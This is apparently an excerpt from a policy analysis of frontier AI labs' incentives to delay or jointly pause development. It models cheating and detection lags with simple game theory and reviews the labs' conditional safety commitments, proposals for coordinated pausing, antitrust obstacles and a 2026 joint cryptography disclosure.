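These models disagree about the price of a delay, but most of the disagreement comes down to one number. Suppose that a lab which loses a week in one round of releases begins the next round ρ weeks behind where it would have been, and that the same happens in every later round. The total over all rounds is

weeks lost = d / (1 − ρ), if ρ is less than 1

A lab that delays a release by 4 weeks loses 4 weeks in total if ρ is 0, 8 weeks if it is 0.5 and 40 weeks if it is 0.9. If ρ is 1 or more, the lab never makes up the lost time, and the total loss grows without limit.

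The number of prizes matters less than it seems to, because the gap left by a delay can shrink before the decisive race begins. If ρ is 0.5 and the decisive race is six rounds away, a four-week delay now leaves the lab less than half a day behind when that race starts. If ρ is 1.1, the lab starts about seven weeks behind. A delay therefore hurts the lab more when leads compound, or when the next round might be the last one that matters, than when leads fade and nothing decisive is close.

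The release record up to mid-2026 looks more like the case where leads fade. But a lab that expects recursive self-improvement within a round or two has reason to protect a lead of even a few days, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Two labs could therefore agree about the whole history of leapfrogging and still disagree about how much a lab gives up by delaying.

### When a joint pause holds

If all the labs pause together, none falls behind, but each has a chance to cheat. Suppose two labs pause training. During the pause, each is better off by v a week than it would be in a race, because it faces less risk of a catastrophe that would ruin it too. A lab that secretly resumes training gains an extra g a week until the other notices, after k weeks. The pause then ends for good, and the lab that cheated loses v in every later week.

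Let δ be the weight a lab gives to each week compared with the one before. It is less than 1 because the lab is impatient and because the pause might have ended anyway. Cheating brings in g × (1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)), which equals g(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). The lost value of the pause is vδ^k/(1 − δ). The labs keep the pause if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

v / g ≥ 1/δ^k − 1

The table uses a gain from cheating of $100 million a week and δ = 0.98, which would fit a pause expected to last about 50 more weeks.

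| Weeks until detection (k) | Smallest weekly value of the pause (v) that prevents cheating |
|---|---|
| 4 | $8 million |
| 13 | $30 million |
| 26 | $69 million |
| 52 | $186 million |

Slow detection gives a cheating lab longer to profit and delays its punishment. These amounts may look small for companies worth a trillion dollars, but v, the weekly value of a pause to a lab, depends on how much danger the lab believes it is in. If a lab worth $1 trillion believes a pause lowers its weekly chance of ruin by one in 10,000, the pause is worth $100 million a week to it. If it believes the reduction is only one in 100,000, the pause is worth $10 million a week and holds only if the other labs would detect cheating within about four weeks. The lab's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so a pause can fail even when it is well worth keeping for the world.

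A fixed end date makes a joint pause harder to sustain. In the last k weeks, nobody can catch cheating in time for it to matter, so the labs expect each other to cheat then. They therefore have nothing to lose by cheating in the k weeks before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first day. A pause that ends when some safety condition is met, at a date nobody can predict, avoids this problem better than a six-month pause does.

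Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a richer version. Two firms choose their speed week by week, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The risk of disaster appears once the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The result depends on the size of the risk:

- If it is low, the firms race, and no threat can keep them at a safe pace.
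- If it is intermediate, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If it is high, a leader would rather slow down even against a rival that never does, so racing at all times is no longer stable.

Hidden progress matters only in the intermediate range, where the firms can keep a safe pace only if each sees the other's work within some maximum lag. In one of the paper's examples, simplified here to a constant risk, raising that risk by half (from 0.6 to 0.9) makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. Labs that are more worried can therefore tolerate slower monitoring. Punishment also can't remove all of a cheating firm's lead. If safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, a firm that cheats for eight weeks before detection keeps a lead equal to four weeks of racing.

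A threat to resume the race must also be credible, since racing endangers the lab that carries it out. The threat is credible when the risk is intermediate, because a lab whose rival is racing does best to race too. It isn't credible when the risk is high, but the labs hardly need it in that case.

Detection also matters for honest labs. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that would each stop for good if the other did. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race forever even though both would prefer to stop. The paper quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who would welcome a general pause but says it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

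Trust matters in the same way. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that never stops racing. With little trust, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. With a lot of trust, they almost certainly stop. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Fast enough detection still makes stopping stable.

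### Both effects of a narrow gap

When labs are only weeks apart, any of them could overtake the rest soon after it began to cheat. On the other hand, rivals that close might recover quickly once they resumed. The condition can include both effects. Let the cheat start to profit in week a, when it gets ahead, and stop profiting m weeks after detection, when its rivals have caught up. The pause then holds if

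g × (δ^a − δ^(k+m)) ≤ v × δ^k

The next table keeps δ at 0.98 and g at $100 million, with detection after eight weeks.

| Situation | Weeks to overtake (a) | Weeks for rivals to recover (m) | Smallest v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap, quick recovery | 1 | 4 | $23 million |
| Narrow gap, slow recovery | 1 | 26 | $56 million |
| Narrow gap, no recovery | 1 | Never | $115 million |
| Cheat starts 26 weeks behind | 26 | – | 0 |

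A lab half a year behind has little to gain from cheating on a joint pause, because its rivals would notice after eight weeks and resume while still 18 weeks ahead. When the gap is narrow, any lab might be tempted to cheat. The strength of that temptation depends mostly on how quickly rivals can recover. To deter cheating, the pause has to be worth five times as much if rivals never recover as it does if they recover in four weeks.

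The record of leapfrogging is a poor guide to m. Rivals have caught up quickly partly because they were already working on their next models. Labs that had stopped training would have no models in progress and would have to restart, so recovery after a long pause could take longer than past release dates suggest. If the cheat had used its weeks to automate its research, the others might never recover.

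A joint release delay is much easier to keep than a joint pause in training. Everyone sees a release on the day it happens, and the other labs have finished models they can release in reply. If detection takes a week and the reply takes another, the pause needs to be worth only about $4 million a week to each lab. A narrow gap between labs therefore makes promises to delay releases more believable, though it may make promises to stop training less so. A joint release delay does not prevent accidents inside the labs.

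It also matters why the labs are evenly matched. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their research findings slow down to the pace of the common rule without any agreement, because none of them can get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, evenly matched teams cut precautions instead, because a small cut puts one of them in front. Frontier labs are more like those teams, since they are close but each keeps its methods secret and can hope to pull ahead. Full publication is hardly a practical remedy, because it would also give the findings to developers outside any agreement.

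### More labs, a final prize and an outsider

Adding labs weakens a pause in two ways. Suppose that a pause is worth B a week to the whole industry, shared equally among n labs, and that a cheat takes over a market worth M a week in which it previously had an equal share. Then v is B/n, g is M(1 − 1/n), and

v / g = B / (M × (n − 1))

Going from two labs to five cuts this ratio to a quarter, because each lab has a smaller stake in safety and more business to take from others. Gan similarly finds that more labs make each one race harder. With more labs, it is also more likely that at least one will break the agreement for reasons of its own. If each lab independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 90 percent with two labs and 77 percent with five.

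A large enough prize for winning the last race can lead labs to break a pause they would otherwise keep. In the case of a narrow gap with quick recovery, if the pause is worth $50 million a week to each lab, more than twice the minimum, a lab that cheats gains about $1 billion in total and loses about $2.1 billion. But if the winner of the last race gets $1 trillion, and a few weeks of secret work raise a lab's chance of winning by just 0.12 percentage points, the gain grows by $1.2 billion and cheating pays. The threat of punishment also deters less near the end, because a lab that has won for good doesn't care whether its rivals resume. A promise that labs would keep in an ordinary year may therefore fail just when recursive self-improvement seems close, unless the labs' fear of disaster grows along with the prize.

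An outsider that keeps working limits how long any pause can last. Suppose the paused labs will resume in week X, when the outsider catches up. A cheat then loses the value of the pause only from week k to week X, and the right side of the condition becomes v × (δ^k − δ^X). With a narrow gap and quick recovery, the smallest v that meets the condition rises from $23 million to $39 million if the outsider is a year behind, and to $138 million if it is 17 weeks behind, about the lag of the best open-weight models. These figures apply only to the first week of the pause. As the outsider gets closer, the labs have less to lose by cheating, and because they can anticipate its arrival, the pause may collapse long before week X.

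The outsider would slow down somewhat if it had been learning from the paused labs' releases. The paused labs could also agree to resume only when the outsider came within a certain distance of them, which would protect their position but shorten the pause further.

### What the models leave out, and whether anyone has tested them

Ending the pause for good after one breach is harsh, and monitoring errors could trigger it by mistake. With a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each week, such a pause would end after 50 weeks on average, even if no lab cheated. Labs could agree on milder punishments, such as lifting the pause for a month, but these would deter cheating less.

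Most of the models treat a lab as a single decision-maker that wants profit and avoids ruin. In a real lab, employees might expose a secret training run, which would shorten k. Founders might care about harm to others, which would raise v, or they might badly want to be first for its own sake, which *Racing to the Precipice* allows for by including enmity. None of the pause models here includes a government that could fine a lab for cheating, although a fine could replace the threat of a renewed race without endangering anyone.

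They also assume that rivals can legally agree to stop. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when the public would benefit. An agreement to pause development looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, and the risk of a lawsuit could be enough to stop a lab from signing. Felstead proposes legal safe harbours and official guidance on what labs may agree to.

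Direct tests are scarce. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with human players in a repeated race between two companies. In each round, both companies choose at the same time whether to develop safely and advance by 1, or unsafely and advance by 1.5. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. Theories that assume everyone calculates alike may therefore predict human decisions badly, and simulations with language models as players may not fix this problem.

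The experiment provides little evidence about joint pauses because its rules differ from the labs' situation. Two unsafe companies each earn 2.0 a round, compared with 1.0 for two safe ones, and the danger of unsafe development falls on the company that chooses it, so the players have no shared disaster to avoid and no reason to protect a pause. A better test would make the disaster common to all players, hide their moves for several rounds and let them agree on a pause beforehand. Experimenters could then vary the gap between players to test whether they cheat more or less when they are nearly level.

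## Conditional commitments in the labs' own documents

A conditional commitment is a promise to delay or pause only if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Usually the trigger is that rivals do the same. The promise is credible if the lab will still have reason to keep it once the trigger is met. As with the joint pauses above, that depends largely on how soon others would notice a breach and how much the lab would gain from one. The labs have published several such promises, and in most of them the lab itself decides whether the trigger has been met.

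### Anthropic's two promises to delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in early December. In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
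- Its competitors are careful. It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

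Neither promise to delay applies to ordinary frontier models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. The second test requires overall progress to be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Twice the usual rate on the ECI would be 31 points a year, and METR's steeper trend, on a related index, was about 29. The indexes differ, and Anthropic may measure progress another way, but the threshold could be close enough for people to disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to define.

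How often the first promise applies depends largely on what "soon" means. The table below uses the catch-up lags of the eight leading models from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier to show how many had no rival catch up "soon" under three readings of the word.

| "Soon" means within | Models with no rival that soon |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 7 of 8 |
| 3 months | 2 of 8 |
| 6 months | 0 of 8 |

None of those eight models was Anthropic's. The table also relies on hindsight, whereas Anthropic would need clear evidence in advance. Anthropic greatly overestimated how long rivals would need to catch up with Mythos Preview. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Unless "soon" means a few weeks, the first promise will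 almost never apply.

Even when the commitment to delay applies, it ends before rivals catch up. Suppose that Anthropic leads by 11 weeks and considers any lead under eight weeks insignificant. It could then stop waiting after three weeks, although a longer delay would keep the capability off the market until week 11.

The second promise depends on evidence about every relevant rival, so a single careless or secretive company is enough to keep it from applying. The number of relevant rivals depends on what "soon" means. In June 2026 only OpenAI was within three months of Anthropic on the ECI, but Google and Meta were within six. If Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each rival, it has a 51 percent chance of getting it about all three.

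Neither promise covers the situation that leapfrogging makes most likely, in which a rival is weeks away and Anthropic either knows that its safeguards are weak or can't tell. For other cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. In an earlier revision, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

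Anthropic has used this freedom. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to the model's release. In the essay Johnson quotes, Amodei also mentions pausing some releases until Anthropic had better filters against misuse, and limiting internal use of one model while testing continued. So Anthropic seems to have held back training, internal use and release in the same period, without waiting for evidence about its rivals.

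### From the 2023 pledge to the 2026 rewrite

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to make them safe, it would pause training until its safeguards caught up. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, although the policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

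The next major version, in October 2024, had a wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but admits that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably.

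The rewrite of February 2026 turned the exception into the rule. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- its models had entered what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, which made it hard to persuade others to act;
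- the political climate had turned against regulation; and
- it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements for more advanced models.

The strongest example of the third reason is the highest security standard for model weights set out by RAND, a research organisation. The standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing the weights. RAND thinks it is currently impossible to meet, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had promised to pause until it met such a standard, the pause might have lasted for years. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later requirements leniently, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

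Anthropic also reported that it had been able to meet the requirements it had faced so far at reasonable cost. The old promise had worked up to then, in part by pushing Anthropic's engineers to build better filters against weapons-related requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic was therefore abandoning the promise before it became hard to keep. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

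Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. An earlier post with the same main title asks why any other lab should commit if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

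Anthropic did not break its formal rules, because the policy always included a way to change it. But people had reason to expect that a promise about dangerous models would last until the danger arrived, and Anthropic rewrote the policy when, by its own account, the situation that motivated the rewrite had "not yet arisen". Anthropic might revise the two new promises too, which makes them harder to rely on.

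Anthropic could change its policy quickly. Its board can do so after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Most of the changes were clarifications, and one strengthened oversight by letting the Trust demand outside reviews. Still, a lab can rewrite its policy in less time than the median model spends at the top.

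### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

The oldest conditional promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

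The Charter seems to assume one clear leader. If two labs keep overtaking each other, each may be the closest to AGI for only a few weeks at a time. OpenAI would have to make a hard-to-reverse decision to stop competing because of a lead that might vanish a month later. It would also have to judge whether its main competitor was safety-conscious enough, and would have a strong financial interest in deciding that it wasn't.

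OpenAI's newer competitor clause works in the opposite direction. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI set the conditions that it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

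OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face break-in. By then OpenAI had delayed Astra under the existing rules, which shows that a lab can follow a strict threshold even when it has a competitor clause available.

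Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes a similar reservation. It says that some precautions do much less good unless all relevant developers take them, and that the company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't list steps it would take before relaxing its standards.

These reservations matter more when several labs are weeks apart and keep overtaking one another, because the least careful lab can then give all the others a reason to relax their commitments. If one lab is a year ahead, no rival can release a comparable system, so a clause about careless rivals does not apply.

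### Offers to pause together

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He answered, "I think so", and added that he had long hoped the last steps towards AGI would be an international scientific collaboration, but that no single company or country could arrange this.

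In June, Anthropic offered to take part in a joint slowdown or pause if the labs could verify one another's compliance. The aim was to let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up with the technology (Quartz, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. On 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). The signers said what they wanted from others but did not promise to stop working if they didn't get it.

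By September, executives were talking about coordination too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. That week OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, so it would have lost fewer customers than usual by slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes his statement as part of a growing agreement within the industry.

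Anthropic's position has become less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while promising that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Johnson reports that he was nevertheless enthusiastic about a law that would block the training and release of individual models until they had adequate safeguards. These views are compatible if Anthropic favours temporary, model-by-model pauses and opposes a general stop. But a rival deciding whether to accept the June offer would want to know which kind of pause Anthropic still meant.

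Anthropic also promised to experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve later models. By the formula given earlier for restricted internal use, the wait would set that research back by a little over one day if the new model makes the research 10 percent faster, and by seven days if it makes the research twice as fast.

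The table compares the main promises and statements.

| Source | Trigger | Action | Who checks | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, in the lead | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment | Anthropic | Strong safety argument, or no significant lead |
| Anthropic's policy, careful rivals | Every relevant rival can argue strongly that risk is contained | Delay development and deployment | Anthropic | When its precautions match theirs |
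| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist | OpenAI | Not stated |
| OpenAI's framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax requirements | OpenAI, with a public notice | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Others don't adopt similar protocols | May not follow its own | Google DeepMind | Not stated |
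| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every company and country would pause | Support a pause | Nobody named | Not stated |
| Anthropic's June 2026 offer | Rivals verifiably slow down too | Slow down or pause | Still to be arranged | When society and safety research have caught up |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Call for a slower pace | Nobody | Not stated |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | It trains a model that advances the frontier | Keep the model out of capability research | Anthropic; embedded evaluators could | After 14 days |

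### Which promises would hold

The conditions that let a lab relax its commitments are the easiest for outsiders to observe. A rival's release is public, and testers can start attacking its safeguards the same day. Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on competitors' unreleased work, which Anthropic can only estimate. Outsiders would have to estimate Anthropic's progress as well.

Published reports are too slow to solve this. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the information could be seven months old just before the next report. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but 30 days is most of a seven-week lead. If every lab reported on this schedule, Anthropic would often not learn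 whether its rivals had been careful until they had released something else.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on its risk reports. Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and about once a year a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The review doesn't cover whether Anthropic judged its lead correctly, and that lead determines whether the first promise applies.

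The lab would pay little for breaking most of these promises. I estimated earlier that a four-week delay could cost a lab the size of Anthropic between $0.4 billion and $3.9 billion. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. It also uses a separate document to comply with the law, so I doubt the fine would apply to the promises in its scaling policy.

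Breaking a promise also risks a lab's reputation, but the 2026 rewrite suggests that customers and investors don't punish it much. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months or so after it dropped the pause pledge, although fast revenue growth could have hidden some investors' disapproval. Keeping a safety promise doesn't seem to frighten investors either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it disclosed its delays on 30 November, though one day's trading can't establish why.

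The people who did object were AI safety researchers and campaigners, whom Nolan describes as once Anthropic's closest allies. Their objections could matter because Anthropic recruits from this community. Amodei writes that many employees joined because of particular responsible practices, and that competitors copied those practices after losing candidates for not having them. A lab that depends on such people has more to lose from breaking its word than its share price reflects.

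Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead is more credible than its promise to delay when its rivals are careful, because the first lapses once delaying would hurt its competitive position. For the same reason, the first promise achieves less. Under the second, Anthropic might have to wait while better-protected competitors release, and could lose its position. It would then be tempted to decide that the evidence about one of those competitors wasn't strong enough to require a delay.

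OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is the least believable in the table. To keep it, the company would have to give up its business on its own judgement that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy. The promise predates almost all of OpenAI's investors, and no outside body can enforce it. The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are believable because a lab under pressure would want to use them.

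A lab gives up nothing by offering to pause if every other lab does, as long as nobody expects that condition to be met. Such offers still provide some information, because if Hassabis and Amodei both prefer a joint pause to racing, at least two labs may have payoffs that allow cooperation. But to make its offer convincing, a lab has to do something now that would make a later pause easier to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic did a little of this when they published how their pretraining loss had fallen, and Anthropic did more when it gave outside evaluators access.

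Followers also have a reason to distrust a leader's offer to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A joint pause preserves the labs' current order. When they are only weeks apart, the leader gains less from preserving that order, so its offer looks less self-serving.

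Anthropic also does not have to lead to set an example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that good practices can spread from a company in second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to race for first place, especially since he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, a lab that falls a few weeks behind by keeping a promise loses less influence than Karnofsky implied when he defended the rewrite.

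### Proposals to repair the gaps

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a trigger that doesn't require anyone to know who is ahead. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the capability and put precautions in place.
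5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

In August 2026, OpenAI's finding that Astra might be Critical would have triggered the pause. OpenAI reached that finding overnight and announced it the next day, so Anthropic and Google could have paused their own training on hacking tasks within days. The labs would also have had less reason to cheat near the end, because the pause would have ended when they met a safety threshold rather than on a fixed date.

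The scheme could discourage testing, since the lab that tests most thoroughly is the most likely to trigger a pause for itself and everyone else. Labs might test less or not disclose a doubtful result. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions that differ in how well they deal with this problem. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement with one another. A third option is for a single auditor to test all their models, which makes it harder to avoid finding a problem. The fourth is a legal requirement to both test and pause.

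The labs would also need to agree on what counts as failing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds that no developer could cross without showing adequate safeguards. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, and labs could use pretraining loss, among other measures, to judge when a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or how a lab would pass the check. Anthropic plans to publish its own framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

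Outside verification would help with every promise in the table. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any commitment about pace. Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. In the earlier example, if such evaluators cut the time needed to detect secret training from 26 weeks to four, a pause would have to be worth only $8 million a week to each lab to prevent cheating, instead of $69 million.

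However, evaluators inside one lab can't reassure that lab about the others. Anthropic's promise about careful rivals would be much easier to apply if OpenAI, Google and Meta admitted evaluators too, and those evaluators could tell competitors whether a lab was complying without revealing its methods. Evaluators would probably find a large training run easier to spot than small experiments that improve algorithms, since a large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks. A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away unless a law or contract prevents it.

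Employees could make conditional pledges of their own. For example, researchers at the three leading labs could each promise to stop work on frontier training if 40 percent of their colleagues at each lab signed the same pledge. Nobody would have to act alone, and a trusted outsider could count the signatures and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. The secrecy might appeal to people like the 267 anonymous signers of "Pacing the Frontier". But the pledge would not take effect if any one lab fell short of 40 percent, and management could discourage signing or hire replacements.

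The antitrust problem that Felstead raised is a serious obstacle to any private agreement between labs, though not to a delay that one lab chooses alone. A good motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger public safety. A pause to prevent a catastrophe has a better justification than that ban, but a company's lawyers could not count on a court to treat it differently.

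Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law one of the main difficulties for their scheme, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The antitrust risk varies a lot across the four versions of coordinated pausing. It is lowest when labs each respond independently to public test results and highest when they sign a private agreement. A pause required by law largely avoids the problem. It would also add a decision-maker outside the company and a penalty for refusing, both of which the labs' promises lack. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted.

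### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that close rivals can withhold technical details together. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, though they see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

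If only one lab had withheld its findings, it might have achieved very little. Both labs had similar results, so R was close to zero and either could have published at any time. By withholding the findings together, they can give everyone else more time to switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

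This was easier than a pause in training for several reasons. The two labs were withholding research results, not a product, so they gave up prestige but hardly any sales. Each could see at once if the other published, although a secret leak to an attacker would be much harder to detect. The government was also already involved. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team. The labs' statement announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards against models that could help develop similar attacks, but no pause in research.

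Other labs may be close behind. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Two labs can protect the public by staying silent only until a third developer makes the same discovery, and neither can know when that will happen.
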